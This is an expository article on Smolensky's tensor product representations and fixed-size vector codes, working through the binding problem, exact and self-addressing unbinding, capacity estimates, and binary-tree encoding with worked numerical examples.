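# Tensor product representations and fixed-size vector codes for compositional structure

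## The binding problem: why adding vectors loses structure

A tensor product representation encodes a structured object, such as a sentence, a tree or a line of computer code, as a single list of numbers. Smolensky (1990) introduced it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* for neural networks, whose internal states are just lists of numbers. The method takes one list for each part of the object and another for the part's position, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. Anyone who knows the position lists can then recover the parts, without error under fairly simple conditions. However, each level of nesting multiplies the length of the list. During the 1990s, other researchers developed codes whose length stays the same however deep the nesting goes, but the parts recovered from them contain some noise. These fixed-size codes are now called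 vector-symbolic architectures, or hyperdimensional computing.

Tensor product representations and fixed-size vector codes address the same problem. The parts of a sentence have positions, and adding vectors, the obvious way to combine them, keeps the parts but loses their positions. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, the question of how a network can link a piece of information to where it belongs. They usually ask it about the brain, but it arises in any system that stores information as patterns of activity.

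### Activity patterns as vectors

Each unit in a neural network has a numerical activity at any given moment. Listing the activities of all n units in a fixed order gives a vector in an n-dimensional space, which represents the network's state. Smolensky defines a representation as a mapping that assigns a vector in this space to every structure in some set, such as all strings of letters or all binary trees. He calls the mapping faithful if it assigns different vectors to different structures and never assigns the zero vector.

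The simplest rule gives each thing its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Smolensky illustrates both with NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce written English. Its input is local. The network reads a window of seven letters and pronounces the middle one. Each of the seven places has its own pool of units, with one unit per letter, so a "b" in the third place switches on a single unit in the third pool. The output is distributed, with units that stand for phonetic features. The vowel in "we" has the value 1 for front, tensed and high-frequency and 0 for back, stop and nasal, and the unit for "front" is active for many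 other vowels too.

Distributed patterns let what a network learns about one item carry over to others with overlapping patterns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections leading out of the units in the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern shares some of those units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too. This would not happen in a network with one unit per animal.

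### What a sum loses

A network can hold several things at once in the same units by adding their vectors, which is called superposition. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. If we also make up the vectors [1.0, 0.5] for "cats" and [0.4, 1.1] for "chase", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to [3.4, 1.3], because order doesn't affect a sum. Later stages of the network can't tell the two sentences apart, since they receive the same numbers for both.

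The same problem arises outside language. McCoy and colleagues list the pairs 4−7 and 7−4, "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P", and, in programming, concatenate(x, y) and concatenate(y, x). The problem also arises without an ordered sequence. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, points out that if each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, a red circle and a blue triangle give the same total as a red triangle and a blue circle.

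Smolensky keeps addition because connectionist modellers (neural-network researchers in cognitive science) had long added patterns to represent the conjunction of two propositions, and order doesn't matter in a conjunction. "It rained and it was cold" states the same two facts as "it was cold and it rained". To represent structure in which order does matter, each vector in the sum must already encode its position.

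One crude way to make the sums differ is to have a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. Networks of the period did this with single units. Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, discusses a well-known model of word recognition by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, which had one unit for an H as the first letter of a word, another for an H as the second letter, and so on through four positions. Hinton grants that this duplication is useful, because it lets the network recognise all four letters at once and because a word is identified by which letter is in which position.

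Giving each filler a separate vector for every position has two drawbacks. The first is the number of vectors, which is the number of fillers times the number of positions. Encoding 26 letters in 4 positions takes 104 vectors, and encoding 50,000 words in 20 positions takes a million. In Hinton's example, the detectors for the strokes that make up an H must also be copied for each position. The second drawback is worse, because the vectors for a letter in different positions are unrelated. What a network learns about H in the first position does not carry over to the second, and a combination of letter and position that never appeared in training has no useful vector.

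Fodor and Pylyshyn pressed this objection harder in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a long critique of neural-network models of the mind. Suppose the belief that John loves Mary is the set of features {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. The features Mary-object and Mary-subject share only some letters in the theorist's notation, because a feature has no internal parts. If someone also believes that Bill hates Sally, the set has six features, and it is the same set as for John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would distinguish the two cases, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷.

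### Fillers and roles

Adding vectors can preserve structure if each part's vector is first combined with a vector for its position. Hinton and colleagues described this idea in 1986, and said it should also be possible to recover a part's identity from the combined pattern and the position. Smolensky formalizes the idea, calling the positions in a structure its roles and the contents that occupy them its fillers. The string "aba" becomes a set of three pairs, {a/first, b/second, a/third}, where the slash means "fills the role of". "Cats chase dogs" becomes {cats/subject, chase/verb, dogs/object}.

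The set of pairs is unordered, but the roles hold all the information about order, so adding vectors for the pairs does not lose it. The two occurrences of "a" in "aba" also stay distinct, because a/first and a/third are different pairs that share a filler. Binding turns a filler vector and a role vector into one code for the pair, and unbinding recovers the filler from that code, given the role.

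The designer of a code chooses its roles, and a poor choice can lose structure. For example, each place in a string can be described by its neighbours instead of by its number. The string "aba" then consists of an "a" between the left edge and a "b", a "b" between two "a"s, and an "a" between a "b" and the right edge. Rumelhart and McClelland used roles of this type in another of their models. But "aaa" and "aaaa" yield the same set of role-filler pairs under this description, so no binding operation can separate them.

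Even with well-chosen roles, adding the codes for whole structures can lose the information about which parts belong together. The codes for the strings ax and by together contain a/first, x/second, b/first and y/second. The codes for ay and bx contain the same four pairs, so the two sums are equal. Smolensky notes that the problem persists no matter how one represents these pairs. The same algebra applies to the example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. To keep two clauses apart, a network has to bind each clause, as a filler, to a role in some larger structure, so the code for a whole clause must be something the network can bind again.

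### Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal vectors

How cleanly a network can recover one item from a sum depends on the geometry of the vectors. The basic measurement is the inner product, u · v, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. For "dogs" and "jump" above, it is 2.0 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × 1.8 = 0.66. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, here about 0.17. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

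Orthogonal vectors can be superposed without interfering with one another. Let a and b be orthogonal vectors of length 1 and let s = a + b. Then s · a = a · a + b · a = 1 + 0, the same as if b were absent. If the cosine between a and b is instead 0.1, then s · a = 1.1. The extra 0.1 is crosstalk, the error that other stored items contribute.

Linear independence is a weaker condition than orthogonality but still allows exact recovery. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, [1, 0] and [1, 1] are independent but not orthogonal. The sum of x copies of [1, 0] and y copies of [1, 1] is [x + y, y], so y is the second entry and x is the first entry minus the second. Independence also guarantees that different pairs of items have different sums, which is why Smolensky relies on it. He considers it a demanding restriction because a space of n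 dimensions has room for at most n independent vectors, so a network needs at least one unit per item.

Approximate orthogonality is far cheaper, and random numbers supply it. Draw every component of two vectors independently, with mean 0 and variance 1/n, as Plate does. The expected squared length is n × 1/n = 1. Their inner product is a sum of n terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1/n², so the sum has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and its typical size is 1/√n. Since the lengths are close to 1, that is the typical cosine too:

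| n | typical cosine between two random vectors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly orthogonal vectors than it has dimensions. If each component is ±1/√n with equal probability, Hoeffding's inequality shows that one can draw up to about e^(ε²n/4) random vectors before a pair with a cosine beyond ε becomes likely. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is e²⁵, or about 70 billion vectors, while at most 10,000 can be linearly independent. However, the small overlaps add up when a sum contains many terms.

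Hinton and colleagues observe that orthogonal patterns prevent interference but also prevent generalisation, because the overlap that causes interference in one task lets learning about chimpanzees carry over to gorillas in another. Plate addresses this by building the vectors for similar things from shared random parts. He writes the person Mark as the sum of a vector for "being", a vector for "person" and a vector unique to Mark. Two people encoded this way share two of their three parts, so their vectors have a cosine of about 2/3, while the cosine between unrelated items stays near 0.

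### What critics and designers asked of a code

Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for representations with constituents, in which the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement, and for processes that operate on that arrangement. They do not think better vectors would settle the matter. Their example is the inference from "P and Q" to "P". In a classical symbol system, one rule covers every case, however complicated P is, because the expression for "P and Q" contains the expression for "P". In the networks they criticise, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels only help the reader, and the network would run the same way with any others. They accept that a network could implement a symbol system, just as one could build a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) out of such units, but they think the network would then add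 nothing to the theory of the mind. Smolensky began his work on tensor products as a reply. The wider dispute over whether networks can explain the systematicity of thought is still open.

Hinton, a neural-network researcher himself, asked for something more specific, which he called a reduced description. He started from the way ordinary programs store hierarchies. A record has fields, and each field holds the address of another record. Because addresses are small, several fit into one larger record, and the program can follow each one to the full record it stands for. But an address is arbitrary, and its bits normally carry no information about what it points to. Hinton then imagined a machine that keeps one type of record in the top half of memory and another type in the bottom half. The first bit of an address now gives the record's type, so the program can check the type without following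 the pointer. If many of the bits are informative in this way, the address becomes a reduced description.

Hinton wanted reduced descriptions because wholes and parts are often of the same kind. A room may contain a picture of a room. In "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary", the clause about John takes as much understanding as the sentence around it. A network that gives fewer units to each lower level eventually runs out of units, so Hinton proposed using the same units for whichever level is in focus, with reduced descriptions standing in for its constituents. The network would do most of its processing directly on the reduced descriptions and expand one into its full form only a few times per second.

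Plate later restated the requirement as conditions that a code can be tested against. The reduction must compress the vectors for all the parts into one vector of the same dimension as each of them, and it must be reversible. The result must also be systematically related to the parts, so that some information about them can be read without expanding it. He adds that Hinton gave no concrete way of carrying out either the reduction or the expansion. A whole with k parts of n numbers each has kn numbers to fit into n, and no linear map can do that reversibly for arbitrary vectors. Smolensky's binding, the outer product, multiplies every component of the filler by every component of the role. It is exactly reversible when the role vectors are linearly independent, but the result is larger than either input.

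## Binding by tensor product and exact recovery

Smolensky's outer product arranges the products of filler and role components in a grid. For a filler f with d_F components and a role r with d_R components, the grid is a matrix with d_F rows and d_R columns. The entry in row p and column q is component p of the filler times component q of the role. The usual symbol for the result is f ⊗ r, and for two vectors the outer product is the same thing as the tensor product. A structure with k filled roles gets the sum of its k matrices:

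T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_k ⊗ r_k

T is a sum of d_F × d_R matrices, so it has d_F × d_R entries however many parts the structure has. A network stores T using one unit per entry, and Smolensky calls these binding units.

Take the string "ab", with filler vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −1). Let the role vector for the first position be r₁ = (1, 0) and the one for the second be r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both role vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, so they are linearly independent but far from orthogonal. Writing each matrix row by row:

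- a ⊗ r₁ = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]
- b ⊗ r₂ = [[1.8, 2.4], [−0.6, −0.8]]
- T = [[2.8, 2.4], [1.4, −0.8]]

The string "ba" gives [[3.6, 0.8], [0.2, 1.6]] instead. A plain sum of the two letters would be (4, 1) in both cases.

### Unbinding with independent roles

Row p of f ⊗ r is the role vector multiplied by component p of the filler. If we take the inner product of every row with some vector u, row p gives component p of the filler times r · u. The rows together give the whole filler vector, scaled by r · u. For the sum of pairs, this becomes

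Tu = (r₁ · u) f₁ + (r₂ · u) f₂ + … + (r_k · u) f_k

so the choice of u sets the proportions in which the fillers come back. To get f₁ alone, we need a vector whose inner product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with every other role. Smolensky calls this the unbinding vector for the role, u₁.

In the example, the first component of u₁ must be 1 because r₁ = (1, 0). The second component, y, must satisfy 0.6 + 0.8y = 0, so u₁ = (1, −0.75). The same reasoning gives u₂ = (0, 1.25). Then Tu₁ = (2.8 − 1.8, 1.4 + 0.6) = (1, 2), which is a, and Tu₂ = (3, −1), which is b. Each letter is recovered exactly, even though both contribute to the entry 2.8 in T.

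By Smolensky's Theorem 3.1, a linear operation recovers every filler exactly if each role has at most one filler and the vectors of the filled roles are linearly independent. The proof only has to show that the unbinding vectors exist. For a role vector rᵢ, let w be what remains after subtracting its projection onto the span of the other role vectors. The remainder w is nonzero, because otherwise rᵢ would be a weighted sum of the other role vectors, contradicting independence. It is orthogonal to all the other role vectors, and its inner product with rᵢ is w · w, which is positive. So uᵢ = w / (w · w) has inner product 1 with rᵢ and 0 with the others, and Tuᵢ = fᵢ. For r₁ in the example, the projection onto r₂ is (0.36, 0.48), so w = (0.64, −0.48), and dividing by w · w = 0.64 gives (1, −0.75) again.

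The theorem puts no condition on the fillers, which can be similar, identical, or new to the network. Because the outer product treats its two inputs alike, we can also use a filler to look up its role. The vector (1/7, 3/7) has inner product 1 with a and 0 with b, and taking its inner product with each column of T gives (1, 0), which is r₁. Fillers repeat more often than roles do, though. For the string "aba", the same lookup for "a" would return r₁ + r₃.

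*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) describes the standard method for finding all the unbinding vectors at once, which is to put the role vectors into the columns of a matrix and invert it. The rows of the inverse are the unbinding vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that a full set of unbinding vectors exists only if the role vectors are independent. They also note that independence is easy to get with enough dimensions. If the number of roles does not exceed d_R, role vectors drawn at random from any reasonable continuous distribution are independent with probability 1.

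Exact recovery is fragile when independent roles are nearly parallel. If each entry of T has a small independent error, the error in each component of the recovered filler is larger by a factor equal to the length of the unbinding vector. For two unit-length roles with cosine c, that length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 in the example but about 7 when c = 0.99. Zhang and McCoy faced a version of this problem because they learned their role vectors by gradient descent, which finds them only approximately. They computed unbinding vectors with a regularised inverse, which shortens the vectors but allows a little intrusion from other fillers. With their setting of 0.1, unbinding in the example would give 0.87a + 0.07b instead of a, and the unbinding vector would have length 1.04.

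### Using the role vector as its own cue

Computing unbinding vectors requires knowing all the roles in advance. A simpler procedure, which Smolensky calls self-addressing unbinding, uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. It can be used with any set of roles, independent or not. In the example it returns Tr₁ = (2.8, 1.4), which is a + 0.6b, and Tr₂ = (3.6, 0.2), which is b + 0.6a.

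Theorem 3.3 gives the size of the error. Setting u = rᵢ in the formula for Tu, the correct filler comes back with weight rᵢ · rᵢ and each other filler with weight rⱼ · rᵢ. The ratio of the two is

(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ) = cos θ × ‖rⱼ‖ / ‖rᵢ‖

where θ is the angle between the roles and the double bars denote length. Smolensky calls this ratio the intrusion of role j into role i. If all the roles are orthogonal, every intrusion is zero and the filler comes back exactly, apart from a scale factor. The formula also shows that lengths matter. If r₂ were twice as long, b would intrude on a with weight 1.2 and outweigh it, while a would intrude on b with weight only 0.3.

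Designers often choose orthogonal roles to avoid intrusion, and *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) uses them to show that a sum of bound pairs can be lossless. Others tolerate intrusion. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) encodes words with their characters as fillers and the character positions as roles, and uses self-addressing unbinding because it is quick to compute and proved accurate enough for the task. McCoy and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Coleman Haley and Smolensky, note that unbinding can stay highly accurate when the roles are not independent. These results do not conflict with the theorems on exact recovery, because an approximate answer is enough whenever the network only has to tell which of a limited set of fillers the answer most resembles.

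### Local, semi-local and distributed codes

Most earlier ways of representing structure in a network turn out to be the same formula with particular choices of vectors. A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In what Smolensky calls a purely local code, fillers and roles are all one-hot. In a semi-local code, the roles are one-hot and the fillers are distributed patterns. In a fully distributed code, both are distributed. For "ab", these choices give:

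| Code | a | b | r₁ | r₂ | Matrix for "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| purely local | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| semi-local | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | [[1, 3], [2, −1]] |
| fully distributed | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | [[2.8, 2.4], [1.4, −0.8]] |

The purely local matrix has one unit for each combination of letter and position, like the input to NETtalk. In the semi-local matrix, the first column is a and the second is b, so each role has its own pool of units, which holds a copy of the filler. The word-recognition model of McClelland and Rumelhart uses both kinds. Its letter units are purely local, and the level below is semi-local, with four identical pools of units for line segments. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls such pools instance slots and notes that a distributed role vector,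 unlike a slot, can also encode structural information or uncertainty about how to separate objects. *Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation* (Tesar and Smolensky, 1994) treats binding by the timing of neural firing as a tensor product whose role vectors are patterns in time.

In the fully distributed matrix, the letters overlap. The entry 2.8 is 1 × 1 from a plus 3 × 0.6 from b. The second column comes from b alone only because r₁ has a zero there. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) covers the general case, in which role vectors have no zeros and every matrix entry is a weighted sum over all the fillers.

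Overlapping units make it possible for similar roles to have similar codes. The inner product of two bound pairs, multiplying matching entries and adding, is the product of the separate inner products:

(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ s) = (f · g)(r · s)

With one-hot roles, the codes for "a in first position" and "a in second position" are orthogonal. With the example's roles their cosine is 0.6, so what is learned about a in one position carries over to the other. But when r₁ is used as its own cue, the filler in second position intrudes with weight 0.6. Hinton and colleagues described this trade-off between generalisation and interference. Unbinding vectors avoid it by removing the intrusion while the roles still overlap.

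Smolensky illustrates similar roles with speech, where the fillers are energy levels in a frequency band and the roles are moments in time. A peak of activity over five units represents each time, and a peak over four units represents each energy level, so the bound pair is a two-dimensional peak in a grid of twenty units. Neighbouring times are similar roles because their peaks overlap. The code also extends to continuous time, because a peak can be centred at 4.2 as well as at 4, and the sum over roles then becomes an integral.

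In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a shorter account of the method, Smolensky notes that another drawback of purely local codes is their rigid limit on the number of positions. Distributed fillers alone do not remove this limit, and similar fillers still have similar codes only when they are in the same position. Distributed roles remove the same-position requirement and make the limit on the number of positions less rigid.

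They do not add information as long as the roles are independent. The fully distributed matrix in the table is the semi-local matrix multiplied by the matrix whose rows are r₁ and r₂, and multiplying by the inverse recovers the semi-local matrix. Smolensky concludes that, subject to a few qualifications, a purely linear network, in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities, behaves the same way with any of these codes. The equivalence fails when units are nonlinear. Standard learning rules can also reach different solutions, and damage has different effects. If the unit holding 3 in the semi-local matrix fails, b becomes (0, −1) and a is unchanged. If the unit holding 2.4 in the distributed matrix fails, unbinding returns (0, −1) for b and (2.8, 2) for a, so both letters change.

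### Binding units as connection weights

A network can build T with a set of filler units, a set of role units, and one binding unit for each pair of filler and role units. For each pair, a junction multiplies the two units' activities and sends the product to the binding unit. To store a whole structure, the network processes its filler and role vectors one pair at a time, and the binding units accumulate the products. The same junctions recover a filler when the binding units hold T and the role units hold the unbinding vector for that filler's role. Each junction then multiplies its binding unit's activity by its role unit's activity, and each filler unit sums the products it receives.

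Presenting pairs in sequence takes time, so Smolensky offers the alternative of duplicating the filler and role units. With N sets of these units, all feeding into one set of binding units, the network can bind N pairs at once. The number of pairs it can bind at once is then separate from the number it can hold, which depends on d_R. In slot codes the two numbers are usually equal, since each slot has its own machinery. Smolensky argues that they should differ in a model of human cognition, because people maintain a rich visual scene but can bind features to locations only in a small region of it in any interval of about 50 milliseconds.

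Accumulating products in this way is the same as the Hebb rule, one of the oldest learning rules for neural networks, in which the connection between two units grows in proportion to the product of their activities. Suppose we train a network to produce each filler when given its role, and present every pair once. The weight from role unit q to filler unit p is then the sum, over all pairs, of component p of the filler times component q of the role, which is entry (p, q) of T. Passing r₁ through those weights is self-addressing unbinding. The intrusion of b into a is therefore a known weakness of Hebbian memories, which recall associations correctly only when the input patterns are orthogonal.

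The Widrow–Hoff rule, also called the delta rule, changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error and can learn exact associations for any linearly independent inputs. For the example, it would arrive at the weights [[1, 3], [2, −2.75]], which map r₁ to (1, 2) and r₂ to (3, −1). This matrix equals a ⊗ u₁ + b ⊗ u₂, a tensor product code in which the unbinding vectors replace the roles, so the role vectors unbind it exactly. Smolensky considers using it as the representation but notes that it is harder to construct. The rule needs repeated presentations of all the pairs, whereas the Hebbian sum uses each pair once. A network could also settle into the right matrix by relaxation, but every pair would have to be present at the same time, so the network could not build up a structure piece by piece.

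A linear network can also learn the unbinding vectors. We train it to map each role vector to its own output unit, which is possible whenever the roles are linearly independent. The weights into output unit i are then uᵢ. If the network receives rᵢ and sends the resulting output back through the same connections, uᵢ appears on the input units.

Despite this close relation to a memory, Smolensky treats T as a pattern of activity, meant to let later stages of a network process the structure as a whole. Looking up a filler is only one of the operations they can perform on it.

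### More roles than dimensions

A space of d_R dimensions has at most d_R linearly independent role vectors, so exact recovery is no longer guaranteed when a structure has more parts than that. If we add a third letter c = (2, 1) to the example and give it the role r₃ = (0, 1), r₃ has to be a mixture of the other two roles because the role space has only two dimensions. Here r₃ = −0.75r₁ + 1.25r₂, and the new matrix is [[2.8, 4.4], [1.4, 0.2]]. Unbinding the first role now gives (−0.5, 1.25), which is a − 0.75c, and unbinding the second gives (5.5, 0.25), which is b + 1.25c. A two-letter string with those two vectors as its letters has the same matrix, so if the fillers can be any vectors, no procedure can recover a, b and c from the matrix.

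A code with n slots stores n items perfectly and has to leave out the next one. The tensor code instead shows what Smolensky calls graceful saturation, which means that it remains sensitive to every filler however long the structure becomes, but stops being faithful for sufficiently long structures, so that different structures share a code. Smolensky asserts in Theorem 3.5 that the code for strings of unlimited length has this property if the position vectors are random unit vectors.

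The proof gives the size of the intrusions but no example of two strings with the same code. With a finite alphabet and random real-valued roles, such strings almost surely do not exist. For two different strings to have equal sums, the role vector at some position where they differ would have to take one particular value, which has probability zero. Saturation in Smolensky's strict sense therefore needs fillers that vary continuously, as in the three-letter example. For ordinary strings, recovery fails in practice because the errors are too large relative to the signal.

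To find the size of the errors, let the role space have N = d_R dimensions. All role vectors have length 1, so the intrusion between two of them is the cosine of their angle θ, and we need the average of its absolute value. Choose coordinates so that the first axis lies along rᵢ. The unit vectors at angle θ from that axis form a sphere of one dimension fewer, with radius sin θ, so the chance of a random role falling near θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(N−2). The average has two factors:

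- The integral of (sin θ)^(N−2) cos θ from 0 to π/2 is 1/(N − 1). Angles beyond π/2 contribute the same amount, so the total is 2/(N − 1).
- Turning the weights into probabilities means multiplying by the ratio of the surface areas of unit spheres in N − 1 and N dimensions. The exact ratio has different forms for odd and even N. Smolensky averages two successive ratios, using the geometric mean, and gets √((N − 1)/2π).

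The product is

expected intrusion ≈ √(2 / (π(N − 1)))

With N = 100 this is 0.0802, and the exact value is 0.0800. The intrusion therefore falls as N^(−1/2). Smolensky checks the exponent with a rough calculation. If the first N roles are orthonormal and the next is equally close to all of them, each of its components is 1/√N, and so is its cosine with each of the others. The scanned copy of the paper that circulates online appears to have a positive exponent in the theorem's wording, which would make intrusions grow with network size. This is probably a scanning error, because the scan also drops the minus sign from the rough calculation, where the context clearly requires one. The proof confirms that the exponent is negative.

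A capacity estimate follows directly. A structure with k pairs has k − 1 intruders on each role. If we add up the absolute sizes of their intrusions, the total reaches 1, the weight of the correct filler, when

k = √(π/2) × √(N − 1) + 1

so the capacity grows as the square root of the number of role dimensions. Smolensky describes this as very conservative, since the errors in any component of the filler have both signs and partly cancel. Adding absolute sizes would be right only if all the intruding fillers pushed in the same direction.

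We can estimate the effect of the cancellation. Let all fillers have length 1. Each intrusion is the cosine between two random vectors, so it has mean 0 and mean square 1/N. The intrusions of different roles are independent, so the cross terms average out, and the mean squared length of the total error is (k − 1)/N. This reaches 1 at k = N + 1:

| Role dimensions N | Expected size of one intrusion | Pairs before errors match the signal, adding absolute sizes | Pairs before errors match the signal, allowing for signs |
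|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | about 13 | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | about 126 | about 10,000 |

Both columns set the limit where the error is as large as the filler. Whether a network can tolerate that much error depends on how many fillers it has to tell apart and how long their vectors are, so neither column gives the number of pairs that can be stored reliably.

The estimates are for self-addressing unbinding. Exact unbinding has no intrusion up to k = N, because random roles are still independent, but it becomes more sensitive to other errors as k grows. The length of a role's unbinding vector is 1 divided by the distance from that role to the space the others span. For random roles, this length is about √(N/(N − k + 1)). With N = 100, it is 1.4 for 50 pairs, 3 for 90 and 10 for 100. In a network with any noise, performance therefore declines gradually under either procedure,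 and exact unbinding loses most of its advantage just before k exceeds N and it stops being possible.

### Where sums of pairs run together

Independent role vectors do not help if two structures share the same roles. The codes of "ab" and "cd" sum to the same matrix as those of "ad" and "cb", for the reason already given for ax and by. Unbinding returns a + c for the first position and b + d for the second, without interference between positions, but it cannot recover which letters belonged to the same string. Theorem 3.1 does not apply because it requires each role to have a single filler, and here each role has two.

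Different roles can rescue this case. Smolensky suggests describing a letter by its right-hand neighbour, so that "ab" is the single pair "a, before b". If we use the neighbour's own vector as the role vector, "ab" and "cd" together become a ⊗ b + c ⊗ d, while "ad" and "cb" become a ⊗ d + c ⊗ b. The difference between the two totals is

(a − c) ⊗ (b − d)

and this is zero only if a = c or b = d, in which case the two pairs of strings are the same anyway. But neighbour roles fail on longer strings with a letter in common. "abc" and "dbe" together consist of a before b, b before c, d before b, and b before e. So do "abe" and "dbc". The general solution is still to bind each string to a role of its own, and in a tensor code that means binding something that is already a matrix.

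The second difficulty concerns what a network can learn about a set of structures, even when it sees them one at a time. Consider the strings ax, bx, ay and by. With positional roles, the codes of ax and by have the same sum as those of bx and ay, so the four codes are linearly dependent, whatever vectors and binding operation we choose. Weighting them by (+1, −1, −1, +1) gives a sum of zero, and Smolensky calls this list of weights an annihilator of the four strings. In general, an annihilator assigns weights, not all zero, to a set of structures so that, for every filler-role pair, the weights of the structures containing that pair add up to zero.

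The dependence restricts any linear memory that takes these codes as input. Suppose the memory should output 1 for ax and by, and 0 for bx and ay. The code of by equals the codes of bx and ay minus the code of ax, so a memory that is correct on the other three strings must output 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for by, whatever learning rule is used. The restriction disappears if any one of the four strings is left out. More generally, by Theorem 3.16, if the filler vectors are independent, the role vectors are independent and the structures have no annihilator, then the structures' codes are independent, and the Widrow–Hoff rule can train the memory to give any outputs for them.

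Large sets of strings almost always have annihilators. An alphabet of m letters has mᴸ strings of length L, but their positional codes span only L(m − 1) + 1 dimensions, however large the vectors are. For the 456,976 four-letter strings of the English alphabet, the codes span 101 dimensions, so a linear memory can store arbitrary answers for at most 101 of the strings. It can still store outputs to which each letter contributes separately, because they follow the same additive pattern as the codes.

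The same cancellation is useful when a network has to treat a change of one part as a constant shift. Zhang and McCoy use it to explain analogies between vectors. Under a tensor code, replacing 1 with 5 in second position adds the same matrix whatever the other digits are, so the code of the sequence 2 1 7, minus that of 3 1 0, plus that of 3 5 0, equals the code of 2 5 7.

Smolensky expects networks to need hidden units (units between input and output) that respond to higher-order conjunctions when answers depend on combinations of letters. The neighbour code provides one kind of conjunction by turning the four strings into a ⊗ x, b ⊗ x, a ⊗ y and b ⊗ y. These are linearly independent if the letter vectors are, so a linear memory can assign them any four answers. A code that also keeps the positions needs a product of three vectors for each pair of letters, which takes d_F × d_F × d_R numbers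 instead of d_F × d_R.

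## Nested structures and the growth in dimension

The outer product can also bind the code of a whole string to another role. Multiplying every entry of the string's d_F × d_R matrix by every component of the new role vector gives a d_F × d_R × d_R array, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size by d_R again. These arrays are tensors. A tensor's order is the number of vectors in each product, so a filler bound to one role has order 2 and a filler bound to two roles has order 3.

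### Positions in a tree

Smolensky's main example of nesting is the binary tree, the basic data structure of the programming language Lisp. A tree is either an atom, such as a word, or a pair of trees, written (a.b) with a on the left and b on the right. Lisp's three basic operations on pairs are car, which returns the left part; cdr, which returns the right part; and cons, which joins two trees into a new pair. For the tree (a.(b.c)), car gives a, cdr gives (b.c), and cons joins these two results back into the original tree.

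Smolensky defines an atom's role in a tree as the series of car and cdr steps that leads to it. He writes 0 for car and 1 for cdr, with the first step as the rightmost digit. In (a.(b.c)), a has role 0. Reaching b takes a cdr and then a car, so its role is 01, and the role of c is 11. The whole tree is the set {a/0, b/01, c/11}. Role 1 is empty because the part in that position, (b.c), is not an atom. An atom on its own has the empty bit string, written ε, as its role.

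If every position has its own vector and these vectors are linearly independent, the code for the tree is

T = a ⊗ r₀ + b ⊗ r₀₁ + c ⊗ r₁₁

and Theorem 3.1 guarantees exact recovery of all three atoms. As with strings, a network can also use an atom as the cue, and one linear operation then finds its position anywhere in the tree.

Some sums of bound pairs do not correspond to any tree, because a tree can have nothing below an atom. For example, adding the code for (a.b) to the code for ((c.d).e) puts a at position 0 and c at position 00, directly below a.

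### Taking trees apart with matrices

An atom at position x in the left part of a tree is at position x0 in the whole tree. To get the code for the left part, we therefore delete the final 0 from every role that ends in 0 and discard everything else. Smolensky defines a linear map T₀ on role vectors that does this:

- r_x0 becomes r_x
- r_x1 becomes the zero vector
- r_ε becomes the zero vector

Such a map exists because the role vectors are independent, and a linear map can send independent vectors anywhere. By Theorem 3.12, replacing each f ⊗ r in the code with f ⊗ T₀r gives the code for the left part. Using a second map, T₁, instead of T₀ gives the code for the right part. In the example, car turns T into a ⊗ r_ε, the code for the atom a, and cdr turns it into b ⊗ r₀ + c ⊗ r₁, the code for (b.c).

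The operation cons reverses these steps. It adds a 0 to the end of every role in the left tree and a 1 to the end of every role in the right tree, then sums the two codes. By Theorem 3.13, the result is the only vector that has these codes as its left and right parts and leaves role ε empty. The left part determines the fillers of all roles ending in 0, the right part determines those of all roles ending in 1, and ε is the only other role.

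None of these maps depends on the fillers, so the same matrices work for any atoms, including new ones. Smolensky notes an exception in some versions of Lisp, which define the car of nil, the atom that marks the end of a list, as nil itself. The car of any other atom stays undefined. The map is then still linear if the vector for nil is linearly independent of the other atoms' vectors, but it has to treat nil differently.

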